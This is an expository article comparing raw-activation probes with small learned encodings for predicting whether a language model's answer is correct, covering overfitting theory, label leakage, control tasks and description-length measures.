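# Small learned encodings versus raw-activation probes for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

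## Probes, encodings and what it means to predict correctness

A probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. Researchers want this estimate because language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which makes errors hard to detect from the text alone. Checking every answer with a second large model helps, but it is slow and expensive. A probe needs almost no extra computation because the language model has already computed the numbers it uses.

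Each answer comes with thousands of those numbers, but often only a few hundred answers have been marked right or wrong. A classifier trained on so few examples can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new ones. One proposed solution is to compress the numbers into a short vector, sometimes with only two or three entries, and train the classifier on that. Researchers disagree about whether this works, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which numbers are used, whose answers they come from, who marked the answers, and what data was used to learn the compression.

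### Activations and the probes that use them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's vector of numbers, called its activation or, in many papers, its hidden state. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 2,560 in the small open model Qwen3-4B, and as many as 8,192 in larger models. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a 200-token answer produces 7,200 activations. A probe usually uses only one of them, so someone has to choose a layer and a token.

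An activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token, so the last token of a passage is the natural choice, because its activation is the only one that can reflect the whole passage. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the last token of a programming problem, before the model had written any code. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did the same with trivia questions. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of a completed tool call (a structured request that the model sends to outside software). Reasoning models complicate the choice because they write a long chain of thought that includes several provisional answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used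 an activation from the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained such an answer, and in one experiment also used activations from earlier paragraphs.

Before the answer, a probe can only forecast correctness from the question and whatever the model has computed about it, while afterwards it can also use the answer. Probes on early layers tend to do badly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that performance levelled off around the middle layers. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best.

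The standard raw-activation probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the activation, a vector of d numbers. The probe has one weight for each of those numbers, collected in a vector w, and one constant b:

p(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the products. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training means searching for the w and b that minimise this quantity over N labelled examples, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

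−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Several of these researchers use scikit-learn, which has a setting C that works the opposite way to λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Yeats and colleagues fixed C at 1, while Di Cicco tried values from 0.001 to 10. On Qwen3-4B, Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks for fitting the probe's 2,561 parameters.

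Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a cruder rule that skips the search for w. They average the activations for correctly and incorrectly answered questions separately, and take the difference between the two means as w. A new activation's score is its position along w, measured from the midpoint between the means. The scores are not probabilities, but they rank the answers, which is enough for most of the comparisons that follow.

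### Who decides what is correct

The label y is easy to get for code, because the program can be run against its unit tests and marked pass or fail. Di Cicco and Klassert (2026, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*) both label answers this way. Klassert warns that test suites in real projects may be incomplete, in which case a faulty program can pass and be labeled correct.

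For short-answer questions, researchers compare the model's output with a reference answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess would also be labelled correct. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, extracted the final answer from each output, compared it with the reference, and discarded outputs with no valid answer. Discarding them is reasonable, but it means the scores don't cover cases where the model never reached an answer.

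When an answer is embedded in free text, a second model can grade it. Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find each provisional answer in the reasoning and check it against the correct one.

The choice of correctness measure can distort the results. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that when a correctness measure and a predictor share a bias, the predictor's ranking is systematically skewed. The shared bias they found in practice was answer length. If a text-overlap measure marks long answers down, a predictor that only responds to length will appear to detect errors. Of the seven correctness measures they tested, judge models had the least length bias. Their study covered uncertainty measures in general, but the argument applies to any probe that can pick up length from an activation.

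### Supplied answers and the model's own

In many probing experiments, researchers use teacher-forcing: they give the model a question with an answer somebody else wrote, and record its activations as it processes the text, instead of having it generate its own answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, each paired with correct and incorrect answers. They take the activation at the last token of the supplied answer and label it 1 if the answer is correct.

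In that design, every question has both right and wrong answers, so the probe can't use the question's difficulty to predict the label and has to distinguish between continuations of the same text. When the model writes its own answers, one per question, the label varies only between questions. A probe can then score well by recognising hard questions, even if it detects nothing about the particular answer. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted success better than chance.

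The wrong answers also differ, because a model's own mistakes are answers to which it gave high probability, while supplied mistakes may be ones it would never make. A model can also distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when it reads both, yet still write the wrong one. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report 84% separability inside the model for rare facts, against 54% when the model had to express them. A good score on supplied answers is therefore evidence that the model encodes the distinction, but weaker evidence that a probe would catch the model's own errors. Cho and colleagues state the same caveat about their results.

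This problem goes back to the early probes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced their results, but objected that many of the false statements were absurd (one said that a zebra gets around by flying) and found that the method was still hard to apply to text the model had generated. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had already found a similar problem. They trained probes to find unsupported claims in summaries and dialogue, and probes trained on examples that people had edited to contain errors did poorly on errors the model made on its own.

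The two prediction problems differ in who wrote the answer. An activation depends only on the text so far, so anyone with the prompt and the finished answer can recompute it by feeding both back through the model. Yeats and colleagues did this because their fast generation software exposed only the last layer. The technique is teacher-forcing, but the model had written the answers itself, so their experiment belongs with the others on self-written answers.

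### Four ways to get an encoding

An encoding replaces the activation h, a vector of d numbers, with a vector z of k numbers, where k is fixed in advance and usually far smaller than d. In the simplest case, the encoder is a matrix A with k rows, and z = Ah. A logistic probe on z has only k + 1 parameters to learn. But the k × d entries of A must also be learned from data, so the benefit of the smaller probe depends heavily on which data is used to learn A.

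The encoder's directions can come from the same labelled answers that train the probe. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the labels, removes that direction from the activations, and repeats until it has k directions. With yes-or-no labels, the first PLS direction is the difference of means. Cho and colleagues use PLS with between 1 and 32 directions. PLS chooses directions by their relation to correctness, but it uses the scarce labels twice, once to fit the encoder and once to train the probe.

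Unlabelled activations are much cheaper, since the model produces them with every sentence. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which activations vary most and ignores the labels entirely. That is safe against memorising labels, and it is a gamble on whether correctness happens to lie along the directions of large variation. Di Cicco puts a PCA step before the logistic regression and keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. (Di Cicco calls the result a probe on "raw" hidden states, to distinguish it from a version adjusted for prompt length. It is not a raw-activation probe in the sense used here.)

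Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn without labels. An SAE rewrites the activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. The dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has numbers, so the full encoding is larger than the activation. It becomes small only when someone selects a handful of features, which generally requires labels. For example, Ferrando and colleagues, whose work Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues discuss, picked the SAE features that best distinguished questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

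When many labelled answers are available, the encoder can itself be a neural network. Ghasemabadi and Niu built one called Gnosis, with about 5 million parameters. They had each model answer roughly 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, marked the answers automatically, and used them to train the encoder and the final classifier together. Gnosis takes as input the last layer's activations for the whole text and the model's attention maps, which are tables of how strongly each token draws on each other token. It condenses the activations into a fixed number of positions (192, for example), reduces the attention maps in a similar way, and turns both into short descriptors. Any advantage over a single-token probe could therefore come from the richer input, the learned compression, or both.

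The remaining option is to train the encoder on labelled datasets from other tasks and apply it unchanged to a new task. Cho and colleagues train jointly on three question-answering datasets and test on a fourth that they held out. This is the most attractive option for someone with forty labelled answers to a new kind of question, provided that the model represents correctness similarly across tasks.

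### Scoring a probe

Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

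The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores changes the probabilities but leaves the AUC at 0.83, so a high AUC does not show that answers given a 70% chance of being correct are correct 70% of the time. Yeats and colleagues define the AUC as the chance that an incorrect answer scores higher than a correct one, because their probe predicts errors. Reversing both the labels and the scores does not change the AUC.

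A probe's score is meaningful only on answers that played no part in building the probe. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose such things as the layer, the penalty or the number of dimensions, and compute the final score on a test set. Trying every layer on the test set and reporting the best would inflate the score, because some layer will come out ahead partly by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer. Di Cicco had only 444 tasks, too few to set some aside for this, and used nested cross-validation instead. Di Cicco held out a fifth of the tasks, chose the layer and penalty by rotating through subsets of the rest, scored the probe once on the held-out fifth, and repeated the process over 50 random divisions.

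The encoder, like the probe, must be fitted without the test labels. If PLS uses them, the encoding contains information about those labels before the probe is trained. Cho and colleagues fit their encoder on training data only and keep all answers to the same question in the same split.

### Three positions on compression

One view, supported by Cho and colleagues' experiments, is that the information about correctness occupies a few dimensions, and a classifier confined to those generalises better because the other dimensions mostly contribute noise. A second view is that a raw-activation probe with a sensible penalty on its weights is enough. Yeats and colleagues use this approach but do not test an encoding against it. A third view, represented by Gnosis, is that an encoder trained on many labelled answers outperforms both a small subspace and a raw probe. In practice, people combine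 these approaches. Di Cicco's probe compresses with PCA and then penalises the weights, so we cannot tell from its score which of the two steps was responsible for the result.

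## Why a probe on raw activations can fit a small dataset without learning much

If 200 answers are labeled by coin flip and each has a 4,096-number activation, a linear probe can still separate heads from tails without a mistake. It only needs weights w for which w·h equals 1 for every "heads" activation h and −1 for every "tails" activation. This is a system of 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which always has a solution if the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument to show that data with far more dimensions than examples are almost always separable, which means that some flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates the two classes completely.

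Without the PCA step and the penalty, Di Cicco's probe could have fitted any set of pass/fail labels for the 444 programming tasks, because each activation had 2,560 numbers, far more than the number of tasks. Perfect training accuracy would then have been no evidence that the activations contain information about correctness.

### Two examples per dimension

Write n for the number of labelled answers and d for the number of dimensions. The argument from equations stops working once n exceeds d. But a probe only has to get each answer on the right side of the boundary, which is easier than hitting an exact value, so it can go on fitting arbitrary labels for a while. Thomas Cover worked out for how long. People usually cite his 1965 journal article for the result, but it is already in Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report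 for the US Air Force. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

where (a choose j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of a. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that every d of them are linearly independent. A probe's constant term counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, d is therefore 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions pair up diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line can do that.

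*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that works by adding one new point to n existing ones. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling that includes the new point, because the separating hyperplane already puts that point on some side. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since shifting the hyperplane slightly can then put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

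The fraction of all labellings that are separable is C(n, d) divided by 2^n, which equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is 1 when n is no larger than d, and exactly one half when n = 2d. In high dimensions, it falls steeply around n = 2d. With d = 4,096, a probe can fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 7,900 examples, but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 8,500. Cover therefore proposed two examples per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

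A probe with five inputs and a constant can separate only about 5 billion of the 1.6 × 10^60 possible labellings of 200 points. It is therefore very unlikely to fit all 200 labels by chance, provided that someone fixed the five inputs before looking at the labels.

Real activations may not be in general position, in which case Cover's formula overstates the count, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. Cho and colleagues describe activations as lying on a surface inside the full space. The dimension of that surface can replace d if the surface is a flat subspace, but not necessarily if it is curved, because a curved surface can bend through all d dimensions. Even a one-dimensional curve can do this. Any d distinct points with non-zero t on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) are linearly independent, so a probe can fit any labels assigned to them.

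Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies for a new point. He called the point ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. When n is no larger than d, every new point is ambiguous. His formula implies that, for random labels in high dimensions, this is still true at two examples per dimension, that half of new points are ambiguous at three, and about a ninth at ten. With 200 labels and 4,096 dimensions, then, the training data alone don't determine the prediction for any new answer. The prediction depends on which of the many perfect hyperplanes the training algorithm happens to pick. (Cover set aside two things that help in practice: examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary midway between the classes.)

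### What logistic regression does with separable data

Suppose a logistic probe already classifies every training answer correctly. Multiplying w and b by 5 leaves the classifications unchanged but moves every probability closer to its label. For a correct answer with a total of 2, the total rises to 10, the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.99995, and the contribution to the loss falls from 0.13 to about 0.00005. Without a penalty on the weights, scaling up w and b always lowers the loss further, so no probe minimizes it.

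A finite solution exists only when the classes overlap, meaning every possible boundary misclassifies at least one example. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives when to expect this for Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the probability that a finite solution exists approaches 0 if n/d is below a threshold and 1 if it is above. If the features carry no information about the labels and the classes are balanced, the threshold is Cover's two examples per dimension.

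A probe needs more examples per dimension to have a finite solution when the features carry signal, because signal makes the classes easier to separate. It also needs more when the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of answers are correct and the features are useless, the threshold is 0.255 dimensions per example (d/n), or about 3.9 examples per dimension. A probe on 4,096 dimensions would therefore need about 16,000 labelled answers. In simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite solution existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that the same kind of threshold exists for many other yes-or-no models and for a wider family of feature distributions.

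In practice the software stops training at some point, and the result is less arbitrary than it sounds. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that as the weights grow, their direction converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The probe's AUC settles along with the direction, while its probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. Adding the penalty λ‖w‖² makes the solution finite, but with a weak penalty the probe can still fit the training labels perfectly.

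### A worked example

To see how much a perfect fit can hide, suppose that the activations of correct answers form a round cloud centred on a vector μ, and those of incorrect answers an identical cloud centred on −μ. With y = +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect, an activation is

h = yμ + z

where z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates, independently. Half of the n labelled answers are correct. Let m be the squared length of μ, which measures the strength of the signal, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Someone who knew μ exactly could classify a fraction Φ(√m) of answers correctly. For m = 2.25 this is 0.93, and no probe can do better.

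A probe has to estimate μ. The difference-of-means rule takes half the difference between the two class averages, which gives

w = μ + ε

where each coordinate of the error ε has variance 1/n. With 200 labels that is only 0.005 per coordinate. But there are 4,096 coordinates, and their errors add up to a squared length of d/n = 20.48, about nine times the signal.

A new answer's score, counted as positive when it falls on the right side, averages about m. The noise in its activation makes the score vary with a standard deviation equal to the length of w, which is about √(m + d/n). So

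test accuracy ≈ Φ( m / √(m + d/n) )

For a training answer, one more term comes in. The weights w contain 1/n of that answer's own activation, noise included. When the probe scores the answer, this noise meets an exact copy of itself and adds about d/n to the score, always on the right side. Hence

training accuracy ≈ Φ( (m + d/n) / √(m + d/n) ) = Φ( √(m + d/n) )

Both formulas have d/n in the denominator, and in the test formula it is pure noise. The training formula also has d/n in the numerator, where it measures how well the probe has memorized an answer it was trained on.

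If an encoder replaces the 4,096 numbers with 5 that keep the whole signal, m is still 2.25, but d/n falls from 20.48 to 0.025.

| Dimensions | Labels | Signal m | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 200 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0 (random labels) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 2.25 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 20,000 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
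| 5 | 200 | 2.25 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 (random labels) | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With 200 labels, a probe on raw activations reaches the same training accuracy whether the labels carry a real signal or are coin flips. A probe on the five-dimensional encoding reaches 0.93 on the real signal and 0.56 on coin flips, so its training accuracy helps show whether there is a signal to learn. On the test set, the raw probe has an accuracy of 0.68 (AUC about 0.75), compared with 0.93 (AUC about 0.98) for the probe on the encoding. The raw probe needs about 100 times as many labels to come close to that performance.

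The test formula is a special case of a theorem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008). The paper was motivated by tumour classification, where researchers had thousands of gene measurements and a few dozen patients. Fan and Fan call the effect noise accumulation. Their simulation had 4,500 features, about 90 of them informative, and 60 training examples. A rule much like difference of means misclassified 25% of test cases when it used every feature.

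*Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) proves that averaging the classes, though crude, is the optimal method for round Gaussian clouds of equal size. The paper also notes that averaging performs the same as least squares with an infinitely strong ridge penalty, so in this example tuning the penalty on the raw activations can't beat 0.68. The probe lacks information about which parts of the activations are relevant, and the encoder supplies it.

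In the same setting, a logistic probe can probably fit its labels perfectly when there are too few labels per dimension. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derived this threshold for two Gaussian clouds. With m = 2.25, their formula gives about 7.7 labels per dimension. A probe trained on 200 labels can therefore probably fit them perfectly if the encoding is longer than about 26 numbers. Preventing a perfect fit on the full 4,096 dimensions would take about 31,500 labels.

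### What the example assumes

The small encoding's 0.93 depends on an encoder that wasn't trained on these 200 labels. A one-dimensional PLS encoding learned from those labels reproduces the raw probe, because the first PLS direction is the difference of means. The final classifier has only two parameters to fit, but it still scores 1.00 on the training set and 0.68 on the test set, because all the overfitting happens when PLS fits the direction. Cover's count can't rule out this overfitting, since it assumes that the points were fixed before the labels were. For the same reason, the calculation above doesn't predict how well the PLS encodings of Cho and colleagues would perform.

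Learning an encoding from the same labels can work if the signal is concentrated in a few of the measured features, as it was in Fan and Fan's experiment. They ranked their 4,500 features by how clearly each one separated the two classes in the 60 training examples and kept only the top-ranked ones. At the best cutoff, this reduced the error from 25% to 1.3%. Ranking by the true signal strengths, which are unknown in practice, reduced it to 0.2%. Fan and Fan warn that PCA and PLS projections are likely to do poorly when they spread their weight over many features, because the noise then accumulates again.

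The other assumption, which makes d/n so large, is that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose instead that 50 directions have variance 1, the remaining 4,046 have variance 0.01, and the signal lies among the 50. Repeating the derivation with these variances gives the raw difference-of-means probe a training accuracy of 0.96 and a test accuracy of 0.92, still with 200 labels. The weak directions contribute almost nothing to w, so the probe behaves as if it had about 50 dimensions, and a five-dimensional encoding can improve on it very little. The argument for compression is much weaker if activations look like this. A ridge penalty may also provide much of an encoder's benefit, because it shrinks the weights on weak directions most.

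This change does not affect separability. Candès and Sur point out that stretching or squeezing the directions never makes separable data inseparable, as long as no direction is squeezed to zero. A logistic probe without a penalty could still fit any labelling of the 200 answers, but it would need enormous weights on the weak directions.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

People in pattern recognition long followed a rule of thumb, drawn from Cover's count, of cutting the number of features to at most half the number of examples before training a classifier. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* describes how its writer passed this rule on for 25 years before deciding that something was wrong with it. The count shows which labels a classifier could fit, but not how well the classifier will do on new examples when the labels have a real pattern behind them.

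If m in the Gaussian example is raised to 14, with the same 4,096 dimensions and 200 labels, training accuracy stays at 1.00 and test accuracy is now 0.99. If 20 of the training labels are then flipped, the difference-of-means rule fits all the correct labels and about 19 of the 20 wrong ones, and it still classifies about 98% of new answers correctly.

This works because random vectors in high dimensions barely overlap. The noise from each training answer adds 20.48 to that answer's own score, which is enough for the probe to fit even a wrong label. On a new answer, the same noise contributes a random amount of typical size √d/n, or 0.32. The 200 contributions have mixed signs and add up to about 4.5, which is small compared with a signal of 14 but not with one of 2.25. So in this example m has to be well above √(d/n) for memorisation to be harmless.

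Benign overfitting is a perfect fit to noisy labels that still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterises when it happens for linear regression that fits every training value with the smallest possible weights. The directions that are unimportant for prediction must greatly outnumber the examples, so that the fit can spread the label errors thinly across them. The variance must also be suitably distributed across directions, which is much harder to meet in infinite dimensions than when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. A probe with 4,096 dimensions has far more directions than examples when trained on 200 labels, but fewer when trained on 5,000.

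For classification, *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) proves that maximum-margin and least-squares classifiers can also come close to the best possible error despite fitting wrong labels, if there are enough features and the class centres are far enough apart. The theory is less complete for data that look less like the example. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) describes the noisy-label case as poorly studied, with most existing guarantees limited to special distributions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that adding a constant term leaves the threshold unchanged when the noise is equal in all directions, but that the effect depends on the covariance. For fits that minimise some other measure of weight size, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that results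 can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. Even with these results, we can't tell from a perfect training score whether a correctness probe has overfitted benignly, so we have to test it on held-out answers.

Deng and colleagues studied a related effect, double descent, by training logistic classifiers on more and more features and tracking the test error. The error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, but it started falling again just past the point where the data became separable. In some of their settings, the error was lowest in this second region, where the training error is zero. This looks like an argument against compression, because it suggests that adding dimensions could also help a probe that overfits.

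But in their setup every added feature carried some signal, so the total signal grew with the number of features. They attribute the second descent partly to this and partly to gradient descent's preference for a large margin. In the worked example above, the other 4,091 dimensions contain no signal, and adding them to the five useful ones lowers the accuracy of the difference-of-means rule from 0.93 to 0.68. Double descent is a reason to keep dimensions that carry information about correctness, but it is hard to identify those dimensions with only 200 labels.

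## What the gap between training and test scores shows and what it hides

Suppose a raw-activation probe has an AUC of 1.00 on its training answers and 0.88 on held-out ones, while a probe on a five-number encoding has 0.80 on both. The train-test gap is 0.12 for the raw probe and zero for the encoding probe. The raw probe is still better, because it scores the correct answer higher in 88% of held-out pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, compared with 80% for the encoding probe. A probe that gave every answer the same score would also have a gap of zero, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

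The gap measures how far the training score overstates performance on new answers. It is useful for deciding what to try next, but not for ranking two methods. If the gap is large, more labels, a stronger penalty or a smaller encoding may raise the test score. If both scores are low and close together, none of these is likely to help much. The layer may contain little information about correctness, the encoder may have discarded it, or the penalty may already be too strong.

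This reasoning assumes that the test score is valid. Several common mistakes inflate the score and so shrink the gap, which makes a probe appear to generalise well.

### Keeping the test answers separate

Many datasets contain several answers to each question, and all the answers to a question have to go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 maths problems ten times, nearly always solving some and nearly always failing others. If the 1,000 attempts are split at random between the two sets, a probe can identify a problem from its activation and predict that problem's usual result. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split their data by problem for this reason in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Di Cicco avoided the difficulty by using one attempt per task.

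The rule against fitting an encoder on test answers also applies to scaling the activations. Breaking it inflates test scores most with PLS. In the coin-flip version of the earlier Gaussian example, with 4,096 dimensions, 200 training answers and 50 test answers, there is nothing to learn. But if a single PLS direction is fitted to all 250 answers and the probe is then trained on the 200, the probe will classify practically all 50 test answers correctly, because the direction contains the noise of the test answers along with their labels. PCA and scaling ignore the labels, so they leak much less, but fitting them only on the training answers has no downside.

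The layer and penalty also need to be chosen without using the test answers, which nested cross-validation ensures. Di Cicco compared 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalties, using only the training answers of each split. The length of an encoding needs to be chosen the same way. Trying encodings of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions on the test set and reporting the best gives compression six attempts and the raw probe one. If the six scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best score would overstate the true AUC by about 0.05 on average. The actual overstatement would be smaller, because the errors of scores on the same test answers tend to be correlated.

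### Learning curves and shuffled labels

With a clean split, one can refit the probe on 50, 100, 200 and more labels and plot the training and test scores each time, keeping the test set fixed. In the Gaussian example, the raw probe's training and test accuracies were 0.32 apart at 200 labels and 0.02 apart at 20,000. If the two curves are still converging at the largest label count, the probe is probably fitting noise and more labels would probably help, but not if the curves have already met. An encoding may have a higher test score than the raw probe at 100 labels and a lower one at 5,000, so comparing them at a single label count can mislead in either direction.

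Another check is to shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the encoder and the choice of layer. The test AUC should then be close to 0.5, and a higher value points to a leak. The training score on shuffled labels measures how much the probe can memorise. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, ran this check on probes that predict how badly GPT-2 will do on the next token. The probe's correlation was 0.292 with the real labels and averaged 0.014 over ten shuffles, with little variation. Ten shuffles are enough for a difference that large but too few for a probe near chance, since a probe with no real signal would beat all ten about one time in eleven.

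Shuffling can also miss a leak. In the earlier example of maths problems with ten attempts each, a careless split puts attempts at the same problem in both the training and test sets. The probe exploits the agreement between the labels of those attempts, but shuffling the 1,000 labels individually destroys that agreement, so the shuffled AUC comes out at 0.5 and the leak goes undetected. Exposing it requires drawing one random label for each problem and giving it to all ten attempts. A probe that recognises problems will then score well on labels unrelated to correctness.

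### Control tasks

The idea of random labels that follow some structure comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test text also occur in the training text, so the memorised tags still work there. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

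| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network could memorise far more than the others. The train-test gap doesn't show this, because the memorised tags also apply to the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore say that the usual practice of regularising to reduce the gap isn't enough to make a probe selective. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs during training, was the most popular regularisation method at the time, but it didn't reliably make the neural networks more selective.

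The ten-dimensional probes are the closest thing to a small encoding in these experiments. Limiting the probe to ten dimensions reduced memorisation and barely lowered accuracy on the real task, but didn't improve it. The probes were trained on about 950,000 labelled words, so the result doesn't show how compression would affect a probe trained on 200 labels.

Control scores don't cleanly measure a probe's capacity, because a high score can also come from how easily the word's identity can be read from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but gets a single tag in the control, so the ideal solver is a "pure memorizer". In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its real-task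 accuracy. That would make it the least selective method compared, which conflicts with the paper's other evidence. The paper's explanation is that activations contain information about the control labels because they contain the word's identity.

Correctness probes usually need controls for something other than word identity, such as an activation's position or a problem's difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in a chain of thought than with later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control in the paper shuffles the success labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.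 The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position. For programming tasks, shuffling pass and fail labels within each difficulty level would similarly show how much of a probe's score comes from telling easy problems from hard ones.

### Counting the labels a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard that accuracy is to achieve. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the true label, an efficient code takes only −log₂ p bits, or 0.32 bits when p is 0.8.

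Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block at one bit per label. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue in this way. With t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ + Σ −log₂ p(true label)

where the sum runs over all later labels and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early.

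Suppose there are 400 labelled answers, and Alice and Bob retrain the probe after 50, 100 and 200. One probe gives the true labels a typical probability of 0.6 after 50 labels, 0.7 after 100 and 0.8 after 200. Its total codelength is 50 + 36.8 + 51.5 + 64.4, or about 203 bits. Another probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 200 labels and then reaches 0.8, for a total of about 264 bits. The two probes perform equally well after 200 labels, so the second probe's extra bits come from its slower learning. Voita and Titov note that this total is closely related to the area under the learning curve.

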